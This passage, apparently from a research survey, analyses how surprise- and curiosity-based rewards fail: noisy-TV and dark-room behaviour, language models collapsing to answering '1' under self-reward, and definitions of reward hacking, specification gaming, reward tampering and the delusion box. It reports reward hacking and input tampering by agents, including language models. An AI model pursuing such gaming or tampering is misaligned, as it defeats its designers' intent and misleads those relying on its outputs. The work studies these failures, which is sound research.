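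The third remedy was to have the original model vote once on every problem and keep those labels. Training became much more stable, and the results were about as good. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model exploited a fixed scorer. The fixed labels differ across most problems, so a model that always answers 1 earns little, whereas a fixed scorer rates whatever text the model writes, so the model can still look for text that scores well.

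#### Later attempts to prevent collapse

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that accuracy under majority voting fell sharply in three Qwen models trained on an easier set of maths problems. Its own method also uses rephrased versions of each question, and its votes remained accurate. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can overturn a popular but false answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors each problem during training, recording how dominant the leading answer is and how often the lead changes.

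*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) questions whether better monitoring or tuning is enough. It compared several rewards based on a model's own outputs and concluded that they all amplify what the model already prefers. This helps if the model tends to be confident when it is right, but every method tested eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. The paper still recommends these rewards for short training on a test set, and describes rewards that check answers externally as more promising. Intuitor's stability doesn't rule out eventual collapse, because Zhao and colleagues trained for only one or two passes through 7,500 problems.

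### How far this resembles a dark room

The collapsed model resembles the agent in the dark room. Both earn reward for predictability, and both find a constant outcome that earns the maximum, so neither has any reason to leave it. In a sense the model is also as well calibrated as the agent, because it assigns high probability to writing 1 and then writes 1. It gets the mathematics wrong, but this doesn't lower its reward, which doesn't measure correctness.

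A dark-room agent has to find a place where its observations stay constant, and whether one exists depends on the environment, so a changing environment protected the surprise-minimising agents in Tetris. With language models, by contrast, a stream of new questions led to the collapse and a small fixed set prevented it. A language model can write 1 whatever the question is, so it doesn't need to find a constant environment.

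The other difference is that rewarding a language model's certainty helps at first. The agent in the three-room world learned nothing on its way to the dark room, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its accuracy before it collapsed. Confidence is correlated with correctness in a model that has already learned a great deal from human text, and training on the reward gradually removes that correlation. Wang's agents in household tasks, which learned to predict their observations perfectly and completed no tasks, are a closer match to the original problem because their observations came from an environment.

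### Rewarding uncertainty

Training on known answers also makes a model more predictable, sometimes too predictable. A model that solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, but a model that has settled on a wrong answer will fail however often it tries. Designers therefore sometimes try to keep entropy up during training. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* does this by adjusting the limits on how far each update can change the model, and reports that higher entropy could raise the chance of at least one success in several attempts without lowering average accuracy.

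A more direct way is to add a bonus for entropy to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = correctness + β · average entropy per token

Choosing every token uniformly at random gives the highest possible entropy, about 17.2 bits per token for a vocabulary of 150,000. Suppose the bonus weight β is 0.01 and coherent text has an entropy of 0.5 bits per token. A correct, coherent response gets a reward of 1.005 and random text only 0.17, so the bonus does no harm. But if the problem is too hard for the model, a coherent attempt gets 0.005, and random text gets over 30 times as much. Even a small bonus can determine what the model learns wherever the main reward is always zero, unless the designer caps it.

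This is close to the noisy-TV problem, particularly the version with a remote control, because the model triggers the noise itself. The reward for correct answers competes with the noise, as the goal competed with the television in the maze.

It is less clear whether an entropy bonus makes models drift into nonsense. Zuo and colleagues describe unsuccessful runs on AIME 2024 in which entropy stayed high throughout training, and the model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment produced random words. Neither group rewarded entropy, so their results show that training can leave a model with noisy output, but not how often an entropy bonus is the cause.

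Rewards from the curiosity literature are also used with language models, as in *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration, 2025), which cites random network distillation. Designers who use these rewards have to deal with their known weaknesses. For instance, a bonus for text the model has rarely written would reward random tokens, just as a bonus based on visit counts rewards static.

### Bayesian surprise in automated discovery

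Surprise can also guide a language model's exploration of something outside itself, such as a dataset. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it on the data, and then proposes another. The system scores each hypothesis by Bayesian surprise, or information gain. If the model gave a hypothesis a 20% chance of being true before the test and 90% afterwards, the score is 1.65 bits. The system uses these scores in a Monte Carlo tree search to choose which hypotheses to develop further.

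This score offers some protection against noise. If two columns of the dataset are unrelated random numbers, the model will probably expect to find no connection, and a sound test will confirm it. The model's belief hardly changes, so searching there adds little to the score, even though every number in those columns is unpredictable. The model also can't raise the score just by changing how it writes, because the result has to come from the data.

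Flukes are harder to exclude. Suppose the system tests 1,000 false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of looking true by accident. About 50 will pass, and they will be among the most surprising results because the model rightly gave them a low probability. A search for surprise will favour them and explore similar hypotheses. Repeating each surprising test on data the search has not used would remove most of these flukes.

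Across 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the model than competing methods did. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the discoveries that surprised the model also surprised experts in the field. The model's surprise therefore often reflects more than a gap in its own knowledge. But a chance result can surprise an expert as easily as a model, so the 67% figure doesn't measure how many of the discoveries are true.

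## Whether these failures are reward hacking

By the loosest definition, an agent that watches the TV in the three-room world is hacking its reward if its designer wanted it to learn the levers. The answer varies among stricter definitions because each compares the agent's score with something different.

### Definitions based on intent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses "reward hacking" for an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but goes against the designer's intent. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, much as an agent in a dark room gets a perfect score by observing nothing of interest. A robot rewarded for cleaning up can make new messes, which resembles an agent using a TV remote control to create its own source of reward.

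Amodei and colleagues distinguish wrong objectives from poor learning. An objective is wrong if maximising it leads to bad results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Surprise is a wrong objective when there is a noisy TV, because even a perfect model would earn 4 bits per step there. The textured walls that attracted curious agents in DMLab are a less clear case. A perfect model would predict them and the reward would disappear, so the failure is partly due to an imperfect model.

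Recent definitions also refer to intent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that exploits a loophole in its reward function instead of solving the intended task. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes one that exploits the literal reward in a way the designer did not intend. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that satisfy the letter of a task without solving it as desired from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. An agent that watches static belongs in the first group, while the curious Pong players whose long rallies broke the emulator are closer to the second.

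Researchers still don't use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" consistently. Google DeepMind (2020) uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats the two terms as synonyms, but also lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for models learning to exploit a faulty reward during training, and "specification gaming" for models exploiting flaws in a task's specification during deployment. A curious agent usually gets stuck during training, so under this distinction its failure would count as reward hacking.

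Victoria Krakovna compiled the best-known list of specification gaming examples. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she limits it to behaviours that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions. In an undated copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the entries from "Aircraft landing" to "Soccer" include no agent that a curiosity reward kept at a source of noise. The closest is a planner that chooses routes through the parts of the environment its model represents worst. It does so because the model's mistakes make those routes look good, whereas a curious agent seeks out such mistakes because it is rewarded for them.

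Some entries are closer to the dark-room failure. A program that repairs software made a sorting routine return an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. An agent playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. The noisy TV's absence doesn't show that anyone considered and rejected it, because the entries depend partly on what people submit.

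### A proxy and a true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced intent with a second reward function. The agent optimises a proxy, and the true reward measures what we want. The two are hackable if there are policies A and B for which

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

where each term is the policy's expected total reward. Changing from A to B then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

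We can apply the definition to the three-room world, with surprise as the proxy and the number of levers learned as the true reward. The definition requires both to depend only on the current state and action, which they do if the state records which levers the agent has tried and how many steps remain.

| Change of policy | Total surprise (bits) | Levers learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the dark room to learning all levers and repeating them | 0 → 24 | 0 → 8 |
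| From repeating known levers to watching the TV after learning them all | 24 → 56 | 8 → 8 |
| From learning all levers and then watching the TV to watching only the TV | 56 → 64 | 8 → 0 |

The last change makes the pair hackable. The first shows why surprise could look like a sensible proxy, because an agent that leaves the dark room for the workshop gains both surprise and knowledge. Without the TV, every policy's total surprise would be exactly three times the number of levers it learns, so the two rewards would always rank policies the same way.

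#### The theorem

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem shows that hackability is very hard to avoid. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of available policies contains an open set, then two reward functions that are non-trivial on the available policies can be unhackable on them only if they are equivalent on them.

A reward function is non-trivial if it gives at least two policies different values. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Roughly, a set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in its action probabilities. The set of policies that depend only on the current state contains an open set. So does the set of such policies whose proxy score is within a fixed distance of the best, so considering only policies that do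 well on the proxy doesn't help.

This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If small changes to the policy can shift these frequencies in every possible direction, some shift will raise expected reward under one reward function and lower it under another, unless the two functions rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same expected reward.

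Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot just chooses which rooms to clean, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because no choice of rooms gets a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward.

This changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms with probability 0.4 and otherwise cleans nothing. Its expected proxy reward is 0.8 and its expected true reward is 1.2. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets 1 for both, so it does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. The theorem doesn't cover the first case, without randomness, because a finite set of policies contains no open set. For finite sets with at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues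 prove that every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it.

#### Hackable rewards that cause no harm

Information gain shows how strict the definition is. If the agent knows the TV's odds, it gains 3 bits for each lever it learns and 0 for everything else, so information gain is equivalent to the true reward and the pair is unhackable. If the agent still has to learn the odds, 16 looks at the TV yield about 5 bits or more, while pulling a single lever 16 times yields 3. The agent can then gain more information by learning no levers than by learning one, which makes the pair hackable, even though an agent that maximises information gain learns all eight levers before it turns to the TV.

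Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Hackability means only that some change of policy would be bad, not that training will lead to it. Nearly every practical reward is hackable, so we learn little about surprise in particular by calling it hackable.

### Proxies that stop working under optimisation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a useful definition of reward hacking should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards that were never related to the goal. If a designer accidentally rewards the opposite of what they want, the result will be bad, but the agent hasn't hacked a proxy. The definition should also specify how bad the result must be, because a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hack.

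They solve both problems with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour before the agent optimises the proxy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and calls it less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

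In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and the designer rewards average speed. In normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Cars trained to maximise this reward block the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway moves freely, and the cars waiting on the ramps never arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments they tested. In one, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Training on this proxy lowered the true reward from 5.86 under the base policy to 2.35.

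#### The three rooms again

For the three-room world, suppose the base policy picks a random room at every step and, in the workshop, a random lever. Over 16 steps, it learns about four levers and its surprise averages 2.07 bits per step. Whether surprise is a proxy for learning depends on the sign of

covariance = share of steps that are first pulls × (3 − average surprise)

A first pull has a surprise of 3. The covariance here is positive, and the correlation is 0.29. An agent that maximises surprise learns no levers, while the base policy learns four, so the agent is reward hacking by this definition.

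Now suppose the base policy spends 12 steps at the TV and pulls four different levers. It also learns four levers, but its surprise averages 3.75 bits. The covariance between surprise and learning is negative, so surprise was never a proxy for learning and the agent can't be hacking one. The trained agent behaves the same way in both cases, so whether its behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on what behaviour the designer considered normal when choosing the reward.

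The definition also distinguishes a risky reward from a harmful one. If each lever could hide any of 32 symbols, an agent maximising surprise would pull all eight levers before watching the TV. The agent would learn more than the base policy, so surprise would not be hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Surprise would still be hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because pulling one lever and then watching the TV brings 65 bits of surprise, while learning all eight levers and then pulling them again brings only 40.

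Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the agent for spending time in states that the base policy rarely visits, which raised the true reward in the tomato environment to as much as 9.17. The penalty suits curious agents less well, because their designers want them to reach unfamiliar states. In the three-room world, the random base policy already spends a third of its time at the TV, so the TV isn't one of the rarely visited states that the penalty targets.

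### When surprise is the whole objective

Whether an agent that stays at the TV is hacking its reward depends mainly on why its designers chose that reward. Schmidhuber wanted a controller that would improve its world model, and Burda and colleagues wanted agents that explore. They used surprise as a proxy for learning or novelty, and the agent at the TV exploits the difference between surprise and what they wanted. It also earns more reward than an agent that behaves as they intended, so optimising the reward harder wouldn't fix the problem.

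An agent can be reward hacking even when it only pursues the reward it was given. The definition from Amodei and colleagues requires a gap between the objective and the intent, but it doesn't require the agent to break any rules. They say that, from the agent's point of view, an exploit is a valid strategy like any other.

The objection is much stronger when there is no gap between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose an engineer needs a source of random numbers and builds an agent to find the least predictable signal in a building. The agent stops at the TV, and the engineer is satisfied. The proxy and the true reward are the same function, so they can't rank two policies in opposite orders, and the agent isn't hacking its reward. If the engineer then lends the agent to a colleague who wants a map of the building, the same behaviour is a failure by the colleague's standard, even though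 the agent's code hasn't changed. To decide whether the behaviour is reward hacking, we have to know whether anyone wanted something besides surprise, and whose wishes count.

Researchers who reward surprise have usually wanted something other than surprise itself. Even Orseau, who rewarded his 2011 agent only for surprise, described it as knowledge-seeking.

#### Learning poorly

An agent can also stay at the TV because it has optimised its reward badly. We can check this by comparing its score with that of the intended behaviour. With the original levers, staying at the TV scores higher, so the agent is doing well on the stated objective. With levers that could hide 32 symbols, learning them first earns 72 bits, compared with 64 for the TV alone. An agent that still settles at the TV earns 8 bits less than it could, and better training should move it away.

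Slow learning, rather than a settled preference for noise, probably caused at least part of the delay for the agents that eventually reached the goal in the maze with a TV.

Hacking and poor learning can also overlap. Skalse and colleagues don't assume that training finds the best policy for the proxy, and they note that some well-known hacks were not optimal. If an agent in the 32-symbol world switches from repeating known levers to watching only the TV, its surprise rises from 40 to 64 bits and it learns eight fewer levers. That switch is a hack by their definition, even though the agent could have reached 72 bits of surprise with a different policy.

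Poor generalisation is another possible cause. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its learned goal does not carry over as intended. Suppose a designer correctly rewards information gain, but every flickering screen in training shows something the agent can learn. The agent might learn to approach flickering screens, and then approach a screen of static in a new building. This would look like the noisy-TV problem even though the reward was correct.

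These diagnoses call for different repairs. More training helps an agent that has optimised its reward badly, and more varied training could help one that has generalised badly, but neither fixes a wrong objective. Changing the objective doesn't always help either. Amodei and colleagues note that capping the reward wouldn't stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes. If we cap surprise at 3 bits per step, the agent gets 48 bits whether it only watches the TV or learns all the levers first. The cap removes the advantage of ignoring the levers, but it gives the agent no reason to learn them.

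### Gaming and tampering

An agent can also interfere with how its reward is produced. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering and describes two forms. In reward-function tampering, the agent inappropriately influences the program that computes the reward, for example by rewriting its code. In input tampering, the agent changes how the reward function's observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. For example, a robot rewarded for collecting diamonds tampers with its input if it tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera, but turning its head is within the intended range.

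Researchers draw the boundaries between reward hacking, gaming and tampering differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into gaming, where the reward function wrongly gives high reward to some behaviour, and tampering, where the agent bypasses or changes the reward process. Everitt and colleagues say in their introduction that tampering excludes gaming, but later describe input tampering as a type of gaming. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the distinction between tampering and gaming imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering, provided the state includes its effects.

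The distinction between gaming and tampering is still useful for the noisy-TV and dark-room cases. An agent that watches static or walks into a dark room doesn't alter its camera or reward function. The reward function measures surprise correctly, so the fault, if there is one, is gaming. An agent that covers its camera gets the same perfect predictability as in a dark room, but does so by changing how its observations relate to the world. This is input tampering if the designer wanted the agent to predict the world, but not if the designer only wanted predictable camera images, since the agent then breaks no intended relationship.

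Reward-function tampering is also harder to define for agents with intrinsic rewards. The reward depends on the agent's own model, and the agent chooses the data that train this model, so the agent influences its reward function at every step, as its designer intended. Tampering would have to mean something more, such as stopping the model's training so that old surprises keep earning reward.

#### The delusion box

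*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines input tampering using an imaginary device called the delusion box. Every observation from the rest of the environment passes through the box before reaching the agent. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged, but part of each action is a program for the box, so the agent can make it output any observation.

Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents based on AIXI that differ only in what they value and how they weight the future. They assume the agents don't know about the box in advance but have explored enough to think one probably exists.

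| Agent | What it values | Uses the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal among its observations | Yes | It can set the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes | Writing these observations can be quicker than achieving the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can write a sequence that it predicts perfectly |
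| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently | Its own programmed output reveals nothing about the world behind the box |

For the reward-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau calculate how sure it must be. Suppose it expects an average reward of r without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If P is its probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

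P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, this happens when P passes two thirds. The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If the goal takes ten steps to achieve and two to fake, a probability above 1 in 256 is enough.

Of the four agents, the prediction-seeking agent is the most like the dark-room agent. In the three-room world, a box that turned every symbol into D would bring the agent's surprise to 0 in any room, just as the dark room does, but only the agent with the box has tampered with its inputs. Using the box also blinds the prediction-seeking agent, because it has to replace its observations, whereas the reward-seeking agent can change the reward signal and leave the rest of its observations alone.

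#### Why the box does not help an agent that wants surprise

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for wrong predictions can't use the box to maximise its utility either. In their set-up, the environment is a deterministic program and the agent writes the box's program, so the box has no source of randomness that could surprise the agent. A real robot could get around this by unplugging its camera cable, if that filled its input with static. The knowledge-seeking agent of 2011 also resists the box, but it doesn't resist a detuned TV in an environment with randomness, so an agent that resists tampering can still game its reward.

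The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is also less certain than it appears in the table. Ring and Orseau present arguments rather than full proofs, and their argument about this agent applies to one that already knows the true environment. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

As one defence, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply by Bill Hibbard, recommends basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. It acknowledges that the model has to be accurate. With an accurate model, an agent whose goal is to collect diamonds gains nothing by faking pictures of them, because its model still represents how many there really are. The defence is harder to apply to an agent whose only goal is to predict its observations, because correctly predicting a faked observation fully satisfies that goal.

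### Organisms without a designer

Some dark-room failures occur in systems with an obvious designer. Berseth and colleagues wanted their surprise-minimising agent to keep playing Tetris, but it could score well by piling up pieces and losing quickly, which is reward hacking by the broad definition. The language model that learned to answer 1 to every maths question also fits that definition, because its designers rewarded agreement in the hope of getting correct answers.

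The free energy principle is different because it describes organisms. Nobody designed animals to minimize surprise as a proxy for another goal, so minimizing it can't conflict with a designer's intent. We could choose reproduction as the true reward and look for cases where low surprise doesn't lead to reproduction, such as Klein's example of an animal that survives but becomes sterile. Skalse and colleagues' definition would then apply, but the true reward would be our choice, because natural selection has no goal.

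Everitt and colleagues apply their terms to animals too. In a 1954 experiment, rats could press a button to stimulate an electrode in their brain's pleasure centre, and they pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep. We can describe this failure without referring to a designer, because the signal normally accompanies things a rat needs and the electrode broke that connection. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition fits quite well if we treat the rat's ordinary behaviour as the base policy, though someone still has to decide that the true reward is health rather than pleasure.

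An animal that starved in a dark room would resemble a reward hacker only if its surprise stayed low while it starved. Friston denies that it would stay low. He argues that minimising surprise keeps an animal alive, so there is nothing in the dark room to exploit. If his critics are right, the theory is wrong, and the dark room is still not a case of an animal hacking its reward.

Ring and Orseau reach a related result for agents that can die. When the environment can overwrite an agent's code, a prediction-seeking agent has a reason to watch for danger, because losing its code would end its run of correct predictions. But it will probably have to make some prediction errors to learn about the danger. They conclude that an ideal agent of this kind would behave much like one whose only goal is survival, although it would still have an incentive to use the box.

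When an engineer builds an active inference agent, the agent again has a designer, and its prior preferences are the engineer's attempt to specify what it should do. If those preferences favour an unchanging view but the engineer wanted a patrol robot, the agent can satisfy them by parking in front of a blank wall, without patrolling. This is the same kind of failure as the cleaning robot closing its eyes.

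## Whether the failures persist without an explicit reward function

The patrol robot parked in front of a blank wall has no reward function, only preferences that its engineer wrote down. The phrase "no explicit reward function" can describe at least four kinds of system:

1. An agent with an intrinsic reward but no reward for a task.
2. An agent whose objective depends on its beliefs, or on how it divides its time among all the states it visits, in a way that no fixed reward for each state can express.
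3. An active inference agent, which has prior preferences instead of a reward.
4. A system that learns only to predict, but whose predictions affect what happens.

Agents with only an intrinsic reward show both failures, as Savinov and colleagues' curious agents and Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimiser did in their mazes. These agents have no reward for a task, but they still have an explicit reward function, since a program computes a number at every step and training increases it.

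### Objectives that depend on beliefs

If an agent can't observe the state of the world directly, it can hold a belief b, which gives each possible state a probability. A reward for states then has the expected value

expected reward = Σ b(s) · r(s)

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) point out in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* that a reward defined on states can't express a goal like reducing uncertainty. Suppose a designer wants an agent to find out whether it took the fair or the two-headed coin from a drawer. The expected reward should be 1 whenever the agent is sure which coin it has. Both states must then have a reward of 1, so an agent with no idea which coin it holds also expects ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.

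Araya-López and colleagues instead compute the reward from the belief. One of their examples is

reward = log₂(number of states) + Σ b(s) · log₂ b(s)

For the two coins, this is 0 bits when the agent has no idea and 1 bit when it is certain. It also works when the agent locates a hidden object by searching everywhere else, without ever seeing the object. Araya-López and colleagues point out that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, for example in surveillance, where they don't yet know what the agent will find or how to respond to it. This is their answer to the objection that information is only ever a means to something else, so a well-designed task should reward its use.

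We can restore an ordinary reward by enlarging the state. If we treat the belief as the state, the reward is again a fixed function of the state, but infinitely many beliefs are possible. The state could also contain the agent's whole history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. SMiRL used a more compact enlarged state by giving its policy the density's parameters.

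Whether a belief-dependent reward leads to a failure depends on what the beliefs are about. In the three-room world, if the beliefs are about the levers' symbols, the reward is the number of bits the agent knows, up to 24. An agent that pulls each lever once earns 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 24, then 24 per step, for a total of 300 over 16 steps. An agent that spends all 16 steps in the dark room or at the TV earns nothing. If the beliefs are instead about the next symbol the agent will see, the same formula gives 4 bits in the dark room, 0 at the TV, 1 for an untried lever and 4 for a known one. Over 16 steps, staying in the dark room earns 64, while learning all the levers and repeating them earns 40, so the dark-room problem returns.

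### Objectives over all the visited states

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) studies objectives that depend on how an agent divides its time. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a), which weights each share by its reward. A convex objective instead minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the shares. For example, minimising Σ d · log d maximises the entropy of d.

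Zahavy and colleagues prove that no fixed reward can express some of these objectives. Suppose an agent in a single room has two levers, and its designer wants it to use them equally often. If one lever gives a higher reward, the best policy is to pull only that one. If the rewards are equal, every policy is equally good, including one that never pulls the second lever. So no pair of fixed rewards makes an even split the only best policy.

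Zahavy and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and a second player that keeps changing the rewards. In one version, the new reward for maximising entropy is, apart from a constant, −log d, where d is the action's average share so far. This reward measures how surprising the action is given what the agent has done before. If the agent has pulled one of two levers 90% of the time, that lever gives a reward of 0.15 bits and the other gives 3.32, so the agent switches. They show that the average of the agent's successive policies approaches the best solution. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore pursue the objective, provided the reward depends on the agent's past behaviour.

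The noisy-TV problem doesn't require a fixed reward either. An agent that maximises the entropy of its states can still spend most of its time at a TV, as in the earlier example with nine unchanging rooms.

Minimising entropy is not a convex objective, and for non-convex objectives the method guarantees only upper and lower bounds on the best possible value. But a fixed reward can easily reproduce the dark-room failure, because an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step in the dark room and 0 elsewhere also stays there.

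### Preferences in place of a reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent behaves like a reward maximiser. They turn a reward R into preferences with

preferred(s) ∝ exp(β · R(s))

where β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. If the symbol for food, F, has a reward of 1 and the other 15 symbols have 0, a β of 4.44 gives F a preferred probability of 0.85 and each other symbol 0.01, as in the earlier example. As β grows without limit, only the most rewarding states keep any preferred probability. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in this limit, the action sequences with the lowest expected free energy also have the highest expected reward.

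The proof assumes a finite number of states and steps, exact beliefs, and an agent that already knows the reward and how its actions change the world. Even then, the standard method of choosing actions is guaranteed to be optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. Suppose one door leads to food 60% of the time. A second leads at random to one of two corridors, with food on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that looks before turning always finds food behind the second door. But the standard method scores fixed sequences, such as "second door, then left", which succeed only half the time, so an agent using it chooses the first door. A recursive method called sophisticated inference assumes the agent will choose its next action after seeing where it is. An agent using this method chooses the second door, and the method is optimal over any finite number of steps.

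Both failures persist when rewards are restated as preferences. An agent rewarded for darkness goes to the dark room whether its engineer calls the value assigned to darkness a reward or a preference. Noise matters when several plans bring the same maximum reward. In a fully observed world, the agent then picks the plan with the highest entropy of future states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open. But random pictures add entropy without adding options. If the same food is available in a quiet kitchen and in one with a TV showing static, and the picture counts as part of the state, the agent eats in the kitchen with the TV. In a partially observed world, the agent subtracts the entropy of observations given the states, which removes the TV's attraction only if the agent's model treats the picture as noise.

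Da Costa and colleagues think the difference from reward maximisation is real. They cite evidence that people explore both at random and deliberately, and keep their options open, and they propose comparing how well rival models fit behaviour. They also note that people told to maximise reward may still explore, because information usually brings more reward later. Exploration in tasks with that instruction therefore can't show which objective people have. A better test would offer people information they could never use, as with the levers under flat preferences. Expected free energy favours looking in that case, while a pure reward maximiser is indifferent.

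### Systems trained only to predict

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a story about a machine meant to predict everything, from the weather to politics. People act on its answers, so the answers affect what happens. It could therefore be accurate either by foreseeing events or by causing them. Demski asks whether a system that learns only to predict would come to choose self-fulfilling predictions. He connects this with inner optimisers, parts of a trained system that pursue goals of their own.

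Predictions already have such effects. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on credit scores. Labeling someone a "likely credit risk" makes borrowing more expensive for them, which makes insolvency more likely. Forecasts can also make themselves wrong. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the route recommended as fastest becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

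Machine learning researchers study both effects as performative prediction, a field that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) introduces the field through results that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon published in the 1950s. As *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains, the central quantity is performative risk, a model's average error on the data that result from using the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those data would not change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

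#### A forecast that makes itself true

A forecaster announces the probability p that a bank will fail, and savers react by withdrawing money. Suppose the true probability of failure then becomes

q = 0.05 + 0.9p

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) examines cases like this one, where the forecast changes the outcome directly and only the announced number matters. If we score the forecast by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for survival), the expected error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the announced probability of failure and q is the actual probability once p is announced.

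| Announced probability | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

Only a forecast of 50% matches the true probability, but it has the largest expected error because it makes the outcome least predictable. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are slightly wrong, but they make the outcome nearly certain.

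Suppose the forecaster starts at 10% and regularly retrains on a large number of similar banks. At first, 14% of them fail, so it announces 14%, then 17.6%, moving towards 50%. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Retraining treats the latest failures as given and fits them, so it leads to the stable forecast, even though the error rises along the way.

A forecaster that adjusts p according to p's whole effect on the error instead moves from 10% to 0%, because lowering p reduces the error when p is below 50%. If it starts at 60%, it moves to 100% and ruins nearly every bank. Both end points are performatively optimal. They resemble a dark room, except that the forecaster makes the world predictable rather than finding a place that already is.

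#### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which learning algorithms exploit auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and it is hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

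In their first test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best immediate guess is 0 for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Guessing slightly over 0.5 for one number at every step raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but lowers the error on the other to 0.

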